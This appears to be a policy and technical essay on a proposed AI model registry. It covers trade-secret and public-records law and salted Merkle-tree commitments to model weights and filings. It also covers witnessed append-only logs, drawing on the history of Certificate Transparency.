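American law protects information as a trade secret if it has economic value because competitors don't know it and could profit from it, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. New York's original bill used essentially this definition.

Alder's weights would easily qualify as a trade secret, and so probably would the exact mixture of its training data. If an engineer had described the mixture at a conference, the developer could no longer claim it as a secret. A trade secret's value has to come from what competitors could do with the information, so a bad safety result doesn't qualify merely because it is embarrassing. The prompts that produced the result might qualify if they revealed how the developer's safeguards work. Under the three state laws, the developer makes these judgements first, and a court will consider them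 only if someone sues.

Once a filing reaches a government office, a public-records request could expose it. The main law for federal agencies is the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the food-stamp programme. Lower courts had long held that commercial information was confidential only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

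A federal AI registry could meet that standard by promising confidentiality, as long as developers also kept the information private. This would reassure developers but make it harder for a journalist to obtain a filing whose release would do little harm. Justice Breyer, who disagreed with part of the ruling, would have let agencies withhold information only if its release would cause genuine harm to the owner's interests. A 2016 amendment also requires agencies to foresee harm before withholding a record, and lower courts have disagreed about what that means for business information.

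The federal act doesn't apply to state offices, so the states wrote their own exemptions. California exempts incident reports, assessments of internal-use risks and certain reports from employees from disclosure. Illinois exempts a similar group, plus any unredacted audit report that state officials hold. The legislature evidently thought officials might obtain one, even though the Act gives them no right to it.

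### When disclosure becomes a taking

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and objected to a law that let the agency disclose the data and use it to judge competitors' applications.

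Whether disclosure was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. From October 1978, the statute specified how the agency might use and disclose companies' data, so a company that still chose to apply had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto's normal remedy was to claim compensation, not to stop the disclosure.

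An AI registry should therefore decide which facts to publish and which to keep confidential before it accepts the first filing. If the regulator promised to keep Alder's list of data sources secret and the legislature later ordered its publication, Alder would have a strong claim for compensation. Announcing from the start that the list would be published would greatly reduce this legal risk but not eliminate it. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the companies knew the rule in advance. A developer might argue that selling an AI model is an ordinary business, more like selling cigarettes than like receiving a special permit for a pesticide.

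xAI, which develops the Grok models, has raised these questions in court. A separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI since 1 January 2026 to post documentation about their training data. Unlike SB 53, it has no provision for redacting trade secrets. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak in breach of the First Amendment and was too vague.

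In March 2026, a federal district judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit continued. The judge accepted that details of training data could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly to show that it was likely to win. The decision was preliminary and did not settle whether the law is constitutional. It also showed that a company may have to tell a judge a good deal about a secret before the judge will protect it. A developer could file those details under seal and use an earlier public commitment to show that it hadn't written them for the lawsuit.

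### Federal bills and a secret framework

By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of its three main proposals for regulating the most capable models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the redaction rules in California, New York and Illinois could stay in force alongside a federal system.

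The bills differ in how closely the government would supervise developers. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so officials would have to assess Alder while competitors might not yet know it existed. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the most sensitive material could stay there.

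Unless Congress provided otherwise, the Freedom of Information Act, including its exemption for business secrets, would apply to any confidential information that developers gave to the Commerce Department. The Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal statute, forbids federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The default would therefore favour secrecy unless there were a specific duty to publish, and a registry with a public record would need clear wording on what that record includes.

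The White House has gone further and kept the rules of a review confidential. After a presidential order in June 2026, the administration wrote a voluntary framework for how the government examines certain powerful models before release. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reports that officials finished it by 1 August and previewed it only to selected companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the text. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, notes that the signatories came from both left and right.

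The coalition argued that secrecy strengthens the largest companies, because they know what the government expects while others have to guess. Publishing a cryptographic commitment to the framework would not have resolved that complaint, since a small developer needs to read the rules before it can follow them. There may be good reason to hide particular tests, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them, but this is a weaker reason for hiding who must submit a model, when, and what happens next.

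### A hash on the redacted copy

The official PDF of SB 53 carries an attestation by the state's Legislative Counsel that nobody has altered the document since its release. The law requires nothing comparable on a developer's redacted report, but a developer could add a hash voluntarily. The following example illustrates how a hash would fit the five-year rule.

Suppose Alder's transparency report states that the model gave usable help with 14 of 200 questions about dangerous pathogens. The developer blacks out the 14 on grounds of public safety. It then takes these steps:

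1. It saves the final unredacted report as a file and hashes the file together with a salt, so that nobody can recover the 14 by guessing.
2. It prints the resulting 64 characters on the redacted report, next to the description and justification that SB 53 already requires.
3. It keeps the exact file and the salt for five years.

Three years later, after an accident, the Attorney General sues and obtains what the developer presents as the original report. This version gives the figure as 4 of 200. The Attorney General's staff hash the file with the salt, and the result doesn't match the printed value. Without the hash in the redacted report, the staff would have had to discover the change from emails, backups or a witness.

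SB 53's retention rule doesn't fully suit a published hash. The law requires the developer to keep the "unredacted information", which might allow it to store the figures in a database and discard the report. Checking the hash requires the exact file, and even opening the report in newer software and saving it again could change the result. The developer could also delete the file after five years while Alder was still on sale, and then nobody could check the hash. The Illinois rule for audit reports would work better because it requires keeping them for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

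The Attorney General would also need a dated copy of the redacted report from someone other than the developer, because the developer could replace both the report and the hash on its own website.

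## Computing the commitment

Hashing one redacted report takes a single command. Alder's weights need more preparation, because they fill two terabytes and an inspector may want to check a small part without reading the rest. The developer may also want to show the evaluation report to one person and the list of training data to another, years apart. A Merkle tree allows all of this. The developer hashes each piece of content to make a leaf, hashes the leaves together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left. This value, called the root, is the commitment the registry publishes. One 32-byte root can cover both the weights and the filing, so the registry doesn't need a separate string for each.

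### From files to a signed root

Alder's developer works in this order:

1. It writes out the weights in the format that the registry prescribes. Weights come in named arrays of numbers called tensors, and the rules must fix the order of the tensors, for example alphabetically by name.
2. It cuts the resulting string of bytes into chunks of 64 mebibytes, or 67,108,864 bytes.
3. It draws a fresh 32-byte salt for each chunk and hashes the salt and the chunk together to make a leaf.
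4. It makes three more salted leaves, one each for the training record, the evaluation report and the data manifest (the list of training data).
5. It hashes the leaves in pairs, level by level, up to the root.
6. It signs the root and has someone else timestamp it.

Two terabytes of weights divide into 29,802 full chunks and a last one of about 21.6 megabytes, making 29,803 leaves. Fourteen levels of pairing can hold only 16,384 leaves and fifteen can hold 32,768, so Alder's tree is 15 levels deep. The three documents fit in the same tree. The registry's rules can require a fixed value in each of the remaining 2,962 places, so that every leaf is at the same depth.

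The rules also need to distinguish leaves from pairs. Two hashes side by side look like any other 64 bytes, so a dishonest developer could pass off a pair from inside the tree as a salt and a short document. Adding a byte to the front of every hash input, 0 for a leaf and 1 for a pair, prevents this.

Reading the model from disk takes most of the time needed to compute its commitment. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool for hashing and signing models and times it on publicly downloadable ones. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, the tool took 1,941 seconds on the largest, Llama-3.1-405B, which is 2,276 gigabytes. At that rate Alder would take about 28 minutes. The 30-gigabyte Llama-3.1-8B took about one second, but hashing slowed sharply once a file was too big for the machine's memory. Because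 the disk limits the speed, the researchers expect other hash functions to perform similarly, so a registry can choose its hash function for security and largely ignore speed.

Their tool splits large files into chunks, one gigabyte each by default, and hashes each chunk. It then joins the chunk hashes into a list and hashes the list, rather than building a tree: H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)). Anyone checking a single chunk of Alder would need the hashes of all the others, about 64 kilobytes at that chunk size, which is tiny compared with the chunk itself. A tree is more useful when the leaf is a single number, or when a zero-knowledge proof has to repeat the check.

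The signature shows which developer made the commitment. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. With Meiklejohn and colleagues' tool, the developer creates a new key for each model and gets a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that ties the key to an online identity. The developer doesn't need the key after signing, so it doesn't have to guard the key for years. Signing adds about half a second. Alder's developer should sign the root together with the chunk size, the number of leaves, and the names of the format and hash function, because a future inspector can't repeat the calculation without them. A timestamping service, or the append-only log that holds the root, then supplies a date that the developer can't choose.

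### Checking one leaf

An inclusion proof lets someone check one leaf without seeing the content of the others. Take a tree with only eight leaves, L0 to L7, and suppose an inspector wants to check L5. The developer hands over the content of L5, its salt and three hashes. These are L4, the hash of L6 and L7 together (N67), and the hash that covers L0 to L3 (N0123). Leaving out the one-byte labels, the inspector calculates:

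1. L5 = H(salt ‖ content)
2. N45 = H(L4 ‖ L5)
3. N4567 = H(N45 ‖ N67)
4. root = H(N0123 ‖ N4567)

If the result equals the published root, the content was at that position when the developer made the commitment. To pass the check with altered content, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same hash at one of the four steps.

The leaf's number, five, is 101 in binary, and these digits determine which hash goes on the left at each step. The inspector reads them from right to left, putting their own hash on the right for a 1 and on the left for a 0.

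Alder's tree has 15 levels, so the proof contains 15 hashes of 32 bytes, or 480 bytes. An inspector who asks for chunk 20,000 receives 67 megabytes of weights, a 32-byte salt and the proof. A laptop can compute the 16 hashes needed to check the chunk in under a second.

### A separate salt for every leaf

Training compute is easy to guess. Suppose the developer publishes an unsalted hash of the number, rounded to two significant figures, and competitors know that it lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ operations. With 90 values from 1.0 to 9.9 and three powers of ten, there are 270 possibilities. A competitor hashing each value in turn from 1.0 × 10²⁵ would reach Alder's 1.2 × 10²⁶ on the 93rd guess. More precision wouldn't help much, since six significant figures give only 2.7 million possibilities, which a laptop can hash in seconds.

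A long document can be just as easy to guess. If the evaluation report is a standard form, and a competitor knows everything in it except three answers with ten options each, there are only 1,000 possible reports to try.

Putting the figure in a tree hides its hash only until the developer opens the leaf beside it. The proof for L5 includes L4, so whoever checks L5 learns the hash of its neighbour. If all the leaves shared one salt, opening L5 would reveal that salt, and the checker could test guesses about the content of L4. Meiklejohn and colleagues address the same leak in a design for committing to training data by giving every leaf its own random value. For Alder's weights, 29,803 salts take up less than a megabyte. The developer could instead derive each salt by hashing one master secret with the leaf's number, but anyone who stole the master secret could then compute them all.

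The data manifest can be a tree of its own. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' design, each leaf stands for a data point or a whole dataset, and the developer can later prove whether a particular item is in the tree. The design uses a secret key to scatter the items, and the developer can prove that an item's position is correct without revealing the key. If the leaves were in alphabetical order instead, the developer could prove that a book was missing by showing the entries on either side of the gap, but this would reveal something about those entries. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each later proof took tens of microseconds. The proofs show whether an item is in the committed list, but not whether the developer trained on exactly that list, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

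### Who can recognise a copy of the weights

If the commitment to the weights is salted, only people who have the salt can check whether a file is a copy of the registered model. Customers of a model that anyone can download need to make that check, so the registry should leave out the salt for such a model. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe attackers who upload models under names that imitate well-known organisations. The researchers also cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, which could have let attackers upload files under other people's names. If the developer also publishes the full list of leaf hashes, a customer with a damaged download can find the bad chunk and fetch only that one. The list is under a megabyte for a model of Alder's size.

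For private weights such as Alder's, an unsalted tree would help a thief even more than a plain file hash, because a buyer could confirm that the file was genuine without having all of it. The thief could rebuild the tree from the stolen file, let the buyer pick a chunk at random, and send that chunk with its 480-byte proof. The buyer could then check the chunk against the government's registry while having only one of the file's 29,803 chunks.

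With salts, the thief can't produce that proof. The buyer could still question the stolen model and compare its answers with the public service's. But a fraudster without the weights could pass that test by forwarding the questions to the real Alder, so matching answers are much weaker evidence than a matching hash.

Salts also prevent honest outsiders, such as a journalist who finds a suspicious file on a file-sharing site, from checking the file against the commitment. A regulator that held the salts could check it even if the developer did not want to admit that the file was Alder. Handing over the salts is far less dangerous than handing over the weights, because nobody can run a model with salts. The developer should store its own salts away from the weights, since a thief who took both could prove that the weights matched the commitment, which the salts are meant to prevent.

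### One model, many files

People can save the same model in different ways, and each can produce a different hash. Newer software might save the tensors in another order or add a note to the file's header. An engineer might split the weights into 400 files instead of 200 (a technique called sharding) to load them faster. None of these changes affects Alder's answers, but any of them can change the hash.

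Meiklejohn and colleagues' tool takes the files in a folder in alphabetical order and hashes them as they are. This is simple and works with any format, but the hash covers everything in the folder, so correcting a typo in a readme file would change it. The folder that the researchers hashed for Llama-3.1-405B held 2,276 gigabytes, while the model's 405 billion parameters would take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

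A registry can avoid most of these problems by hashing the model's weights instead of its files. Its software would go through the tensors in alphabetical order and write out each one's name, dimensions, number type and values in a fixed byte order. Re-saving the model or splitting it across several files would then not change the hash. The regulator would have to update the software as model designs changed and make sure it read only numbers, because some older formats, such as Python's pickle, can run hidden code when someone opens the file.

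Compressing a model changes its hash, whatever the file format. Developers often store each parameter in fewer bits so that a model costs less to run. The compressed model usually behaves much like the original, but its bytes are entirely different. A developer can also change the hash by reordering the units within a layer and moving their incoming and outgoing weights with them. In exact arithmetic, the model still computes the same function. An unsalted hash will therefore expose a copied model only if the copier hasn't altered it.

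Balan and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with images. C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media files come from, can tie a record to an image with a hash, but the hash no longer matches if the image changes format. It can also use a fingerprint or an invisible watermark, which can survive that change. A comparable fingerprint for weights might help a regulator find copies, but it would make a poor commitment because it could still match after small changes, so it couldn't prove that the weights were unaltered.

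The safer course is to commit to every version, or build, that the developer uses. Alder might have three:

| Build | Size | Leaves | Levels | Inclusion proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 2 TB | 29,803 | 15 | 480 bytes |
| 8 bits | 1 TB | 14,902 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 7,451 | 13 | 416 bytes |

The developer makes one tree for each of the three builds and a fourth for the documents, then joins the four roots with two more levels of hashing. The registry still publishes a single root, and a proof for one chunk of the 16-bit build grows to 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. If the developer adds a build later, the top root changes but the older trees inside it don't, so a few hashes are enough to prove that the 16-bit build hasn't changed.

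The regulator also needs to know that the 8-bit build comes from the 16-bit one. If the conversion always gives the same result, the developer can commit to the conversion program as another leaf, and an inspector can run it on the 16-bit build and check that the output's hash matches the 8-bit build's.

The auditing scheme in *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for matching files. The developer commits only to a full-precision model and proves how closely the deployed version follows it. The scheme runs the full-precision model on the words that the deployed model chose, and measures the distance between the scores that each gave to the possible next words. Comparing answers word for word would fail, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and one changed word can change the rest of an answer. Ordinary rounding leaves small,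 stable distances. Lower precision spreads them out, and a substituted model makes them much larger. Guo and colleagues count it as cheating to run an 8-bit model while advertising a 16-bit one. If the registry listed both builds, the developer could offer either openly, and a contract could name the one the customer was paying for.

### Commitments designed for zero-knowledge proofs

Ordinary hash functions are inefficient in zero-knowledge proofs. To make such a proof, software first rewrites a calculation as equations modulo a large prime. SHA-256 shuffles and combines bits, which takes roughly 25,000 equations per 64 bytes in one common encoding, so covering all of Alder's weights would take about 780 trillion. Poseidon, a hash function designed for these proofs, needs roughly 250 equations for a similar amount of data, or about 8 trillion in total.

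The difference between hash functions hardly matters for short fields. A proof about Alder's training compute repeats one leaf hash and 15 pair hashes, which takes under a million equations even with SHA-256.

Algebraic commitments replace a hash function's bit operations with arithmetic that a proof can use directly. A Pedersen commitment to a number m is C = gᵐhʳ, where g and h are fixed elements of a mathematical group, usually points on an elliptic curve, and r is a random number that acts as the salt. Unlike hashes, two Pedersen commitments can be multiplied to give a commitment to the sum of their contents. If the developer committed separately to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations of initial training and 0.1 × 10²⁶ of later fine-tuning, anyone could multiply the two commitments to get a commitment to the total without learning either figure.

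A Pedersen commitment is binding only while nobody can find the number x for which h = gˣ. A developer who found x could replace m with any other number m′ by changing r to r + (m − m′)/x, and C would stay the same. A large quantum computer could find x and so break the binding, but the commitment would still hide m, because every possible m fits the published value with some choice of r.

A KZG commitment treats a long list of numbers as a single polynomial. On a widely used curve, a proof about one entry is 48 bytes, however long the list is. Before anyone can use the scheme, someone has to generate a secret number and destroy it, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Regulators and developers would have to trust that setup, though many parties can run it together so that it is secure if at least one of them is honest.

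Lattice commitments also work well with proofs. Their security depends on problems about high-dimensional grids of points, and cryptographers expect these problems to be hard even for quantum computers.

| Commitment | Cost of proofs about it | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 tree | High | Should stay binding and hiding |
| Poseidon tree | Much lower | Should hold, but the design has had less scrutiny |
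| Pedersen | Low | Stays hiding, stops binding |
| KZG | Low, with very short proofs | Stops binding |
| Lattice | Varies with the design | Should hold, with less certainty for structured lattices |

Proofs about a whole model take a lot of computation, even with a well-chosen commitment. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) estimate that generating a succinct proof usually takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. Their own method uses Merkle trees. The company running the model commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and opens a few that the checker picks at random. This takes milliseconds, but it isn't zero-knowledge because it reveals some of those values.

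Another obstacle, as Guo and colleagues point out, is that existing proof systems for language models work only with whole numbers, whereas developers normally run models with fractional ones. To use such a system, a developer would first have to convert Alder to whole numbers, and the registry would have to treat the result as another build.

For these reasons, a registry should require a tree of ordinary hashes and make an algebraic commitment optional. If a developer publishes both, an inspector must check that they were computed from the same numbers. Otherwise the developer could use Alder for the hash tree and a better-behaved model for the algebraic commitment, then present reassuring proofs about the second model as if they applied to Alder.

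### Cryptographic discoveries in late 2026

Structured lattices have an algebraic pattern that makes them faster to use than unstructured ones. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), concludes that the attack doesn't threaten ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US government's lattice standards for encryption and signatures. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

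However, the panel expects the attack to improve. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the advantage appears only when the degree, one measure of the structure, is extremely large, and that the standards fix the degree at 1,024 or less. Designers of a lattice commitment choose their own degree, and neither CIRG nor Ryan assessed commitments, so a registry would need a separate estimate before relying on a lattice commitment.

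Some cryptographers doubted structured lattices before November. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that no expert would now advocate relying on ideal lattices, a structured family, as a foundation for security. Unstructured lattices look stronger after the November work, because Anthropic found no better attack on them and proved results that support their security. They are less efficient than structured lattices, which would matter when committing to a trillion parameters but not to a few short fields.

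The news about elliptic curves was worse. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but said that the US post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national-security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It told them to check for any elliptic curves except the large curves P-384 and P-521, and for pairing-based cryptography, which KZG uses. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure because the agency's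 earlier guidance already specified P-384, so the advisory would have made the same choice with or without a new attack.

A registry doesn't have to resolve that disagreement. Pedersen commitments often use 256-bit curves, and Valsorda notes that most pairing-based schemes use groups of about the same size. If the inference is right, a developer with the new attack might be able to change what such a commitment contains. Quantum computers would eventually make this possible on any curve. A registry that expects to settle disputes ten years from now shouldn't let its only commitment depend on elliptic curves.

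Signatures are also a concern, because the default in Meiklejohn and colleagues' tool uses P-256, one of the curves in doubt. Someone who could forge that signature could register a false root in the developer's name, but couldn't change the content behind Alder's root. Valsorda recommends ML-DSA, with P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. CIRG encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Alder's developer could follow both recommendations by signing the root once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, a US standard that builds signatures from hashes. The two signatures would take up tens of kilobytes at most, which is little for a value that the developer signs once per model.

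None of these announcements reports a weakness in SHA-256. The agency's list covers algorithms for signatures, certificates and key exchange, so the absence of hash functions from it proves little. The companies' assurance about the post-quantum standards is somewhat better evidence, since those standards include SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions. But cryptographers designed SLH-DSA to stay secure even if someone finds two inputs with the same hash, whereas a commitment would no longer be secure in that case.

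Hash functions can become insecure as researchers find new attacks. MD5 appeared in 1992, and researchers produced two inputs with the same hash in 2004. SHA-1 appeared in 1995 and failed in the same way in 2017. SHA-256 dates from 2001 and has had no comparable failure, but this history may be a poor guide to how long it will last now that AI systems search for attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. A cautious registry could use SHA-512 instead of SHA-256. This would double Alder's inclusion proof to 960 bytes, and the hashing would take about as long.

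A registry can also renew a commitment before its hash function fails. Suppose cryptographers begin to doubt SHA-256 in 2030. Alder's developer hashes the same content with a newer function and publishes a second root. After that, anyone checking the content must compare it with both roots. A developer who learned to break SHA-256 in 2035 could find substitute content that matched the first root, but it would not match the second.

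Secrecy can't be renewed in this way, because competitors will have copied the old root and any proofs the developer published. But to recover Alder's training compute from them, a competitor would have to find a 32-byte salt. The failures of MD5 and SHA-1 let people create two files with the same hash, but did not let them recover a hidden input of that length.

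## Publishing commitments so that nobody can quietly change them

Suppose Alder gives dangerous advice a year after its registration, and the developer wishes it had registered different weights. An official willing to help the developer, or an intruder in the registry's computers, could replace Alder's root on the registry's website. The developer's signature wouldn't expose the switch, because the developer can sign the new root too. An outside timestamp wouldn't always expose it either, because the developer could have obtained timestamps for two roots on the day of registration and kept one in reserve.

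A dishonest registrar (the office that runs the registry) could also show the old root to some readers and the new one to others, which engineers call a split view. The hospital and the regulator would each see a valid page and have no reason to compare what they saw.

An append-only log lets anyone who keeps a short record of its earlier state tell whether the registrar has since deleted or altered an entry.

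### From an entry to a witnessed checkpoint

The log is a Merkle tree, separate from the one that covers Alder's weights. Alder's root goes into a single leaf of the log's tree. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, adds a log of this kind to a directory of encryption keys with fewer than 500 lines of code. A registry could follow the same steps:

1. The developer submits a signed entry with its own name, the model's name and version, and the root. The log adds the entry as its next leaf.
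2. At a fixed interval, the log signs a checkpoint, which states the number of entries and the root of the log's tree.
3. The log sends the checkpoint to several witnesses, independent organisations that each remember the last checkpoint they signed. It attaches a consistency proof, which shows that the new tree contains the old one unchanged.
4. Each witness checks the proof and adds its own signature.
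5. Anyone who looks up Alder receives the entry, an inclusion proof and the witnessed checkpoint, and can check them offline.

The inclusion proof works as it does for a chunk of weights. In a log with a million entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

For the consistency proof, suppose the log had six entries on Monday, E0 to E5, and eight on Tuesday. Let N0123 be the hash that covers the first four entries, N45 the hash of the next two, and N67 the hash of the two new ones. The log sends a witness these three hashes, and the witness calculates:

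1. Monday's root = H(N0123 ‖ N45)
2. Tuesday's root = H(N0123 ‖ H(N45 ‖ N67))

If both results match the signed checkpoints, the first six entries have not changed. If the registrar had replaced E2 overnight, N0123 would have changed, and no three hashes could produce both roots unless the registrar had broken the hash function. The proof grows by about one hash each time the log doubles, and the witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint.

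### How many witnesses, and who

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a single honest witness can establish that a log only grows, but detecting a split view takes several. Valsorda's directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two pairs of the three share at least one member, so a registrar with two versions of the log would need some witness to sign both. One corrupt witness would be enough if the registrar showed each of the other two a different version. A government registry could require five of seven. Any two groups of five share at least three members, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions, and the registry could still publish with two witnesses offline.

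The witnesses should not answer to the government that runs the registry. Reasonable choices include a foreign regulator, a university, a newspaper and a rival developer, which has a motive to catch Alder's developer cheating. Witnessing takes few resources. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes a trial witness that the network operator tested with 50,000 logs at once.

Few mature witness services exist, however. TrustFabric, a team at Google, placed 15 small witness devices with custodians, but Transparency.dev treats them all as relying on TrustFabric's reputation. Both TrustFabric and IPng were still preparing production witnesses in 2026. A registry should also check which signature schemes its witnesses use. IPng offers ML-DSA keys alongside Ed25519, an older scheme that relies on an elliptic curve of the size whose security is now in doubt.

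Witnesses don't read the entries, so they would sign a checkpoint that included a false entry for Alder. Developers therefore need to watch the log for entries that somebody else has made in their names. An inclusion proof also doesn't establish that an entry is the latest, so the hospital could receive a valid proof for a version of Alder that the developer withdrew in March.

The simplest protection is to download the whole log and look for later entries. This is laborious for website certificates, since a single closed log run by Let's Encrypt holds 144,660,325 of them, but an AI registry with a few thousand entries would be easy to copy. Downloading everything also wouldn't reveal to the registrar which model the hospital was asking about. The hospital's software can use the dates on the witnesses' signatures to reject any checkpoint more than a day or two old, so that the registrar can't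 hide a recent withdrawal by presenting an old checkpoint.

### Website certificates

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular website, and browsers trust companies called certificate authorities to issue them. Meiklejohn and colleagues say the logs were created because hackers broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar, in 2011. A false certificate lets an attacker impersonate a site, but with public logs the site's owner can find the certificate and have it cancelled.

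When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to include it, usually within 24 hours (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, *Certificate Transparency with Privacy*, 2017). If the certificate isn't added in time, the signed promise is evidence against the log. An AI registrar could give developers the same kind of receipt.

Browsers enforce certificate logging. Chrome blocks the connection if a public certificate lacks logging information, according to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*. Certificate authorities have adapted, and DigiCert (2026) announced that from 1 June it would log even its test certificates. Users do not reach AI models through any comparable program. The hospital could set its own software to refuse any model without a valid log proof, but most customers would probably do so only if a law or an insurer required it.

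### The dispute over private names

A logged certificate reveals the name of the server it protects, even if only a company's staff use that server. If a bank names an internal server after a planned merger, anyone reading the log can learn of the merger. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction* records the other complaints: makers of connected devices didn't want rivals to count how many they had shipped, and companies feared that the logs would reveal unannounced products.

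Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, began drafting a way to hide names in April 2014, according to the IETF's *State of Redaction*. Messeri's *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis* lists the successive designs. The first replaced the private part of a name with a question mark, which left nothing to check. The next replaced it with a hash, which anyone could attack by guessing. Later versions added a salt, at first in the public entry, where it did not prevent guessing. The salt was then moved so that it appeared only in the certificate that visitors to the site receive.

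In *Certificate Transparency*, Stradling and Messeri (2017) went back to hashing without a secret salt, so that a domain's owner could check whether a hidden name matched one it knew. Outsiders could do the same, so the draft warned companies against using predictable names.

Eskandarian and colleagues solved that problem by having the log show the company's main domain and a commitment to the private part. Visitors would get the commitment's opening inside the certificate. Outsiders could still count the entries, which the researchers treated as useful because a company that knew it had 40 private certificates would be alarmed to see 41.

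A sound commitment didn't settle the dispute, because opponents objected to the hiding itself. Sleevi (2016), in *Policy Discussion*, opened Chrome's discussion of redaction and ruled out unlimited redaction, which would have let an authority log a certificate for a hidden name ending in ".com" without any owner knowing whether it was for their site. Sleevi suggested a compromise that would keep more of each name visible. Two months later, Sleevi (2016), in *Name Redaction*, announced that Chrome would not accept redacted certificates until supporters had answered the objections.

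The most difficult objection concerned suspicious hidden entries, which a domain owner would have to ask the authority to reveal. If the original applicant could refuse, an attacker could keep a false certificate hidden, but otherwise a stranger with a plausible claim to the domain could expose a legitimate secret. Critics also expected companies to hide names by default.

Symantec soon gave the critics an example. Chrome had ordered it to log all its certificates after it wrongly issued a series of them. Symantec let customers choose redaction and put the redacted entries in a separate log, but Chrome 53 rejected those certificates. SSLMate reported that Chase Bank and United Airlines had chosen redaction for public websites, whose names were not secret.

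In March 2017, a participant in the thread *Draft agenda* (2017) said people were interested in redaction but didn't know how to proceed. By July, the agenda for IETF's *trans session* (2017) listed its proponents as "Missing In Action", and the Stradling and Messeri draft expired that month. Entrust, Comodo and other certificate authorities tried to revive the work in November. Eric Mill of the US General Services Administration replied that redaction would complicate software, weaken public accountability and leave some owners unaware of certificates for their own domains. He also said that neither his agency nor the Department of Defense needed it for a planned government system. *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction* (Sleevi, 2017) reproduces the exchange. The group's chairs proposed closing the group in 2021, and *Closing the WG ?* (Paul and Melinda, 2021) noted that nobody had offered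 to restart any unfinished item.

An AI registry is in a better position as long as it hides only the details behind the root. Alder's name and its developer's name stay readable, so the developer can recognise a false entry without opening anything. A regulator with legal powers can also order an opening, whereas certificate authorities had no neutral body that could do this. If the registry hid the names of models or developers, it would face the same objections that defeated redaction.

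### Logging machine-learning files

Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, already applies such a log to AI models. The signing tool by Meiklejohn and colleagues sends the model's hash, the signature and the publisher's short-lived certificate to Sigstore's log, Rekor. Rekor returns an inclusion proof, which the publisher distributes with the model. Someone who downloads the model can confirm that everyone else sees the same version, and the publisher can watch Rekor for signatures it didn't make.

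Signing added half a second in the tests, most of it spent waiting for Rekor. Checking a signature took about 6 milliseconds once the hash was ready, and the whole process never needed more than 685 megabytes of memory. Waiting for witnesses takes longer. In the example in Sigsum's *Getting started*, the log returns a witnessed proof in around 10 seconds. Sigsum's design comes close to what an AI registry needs because it stores only signed hashes.

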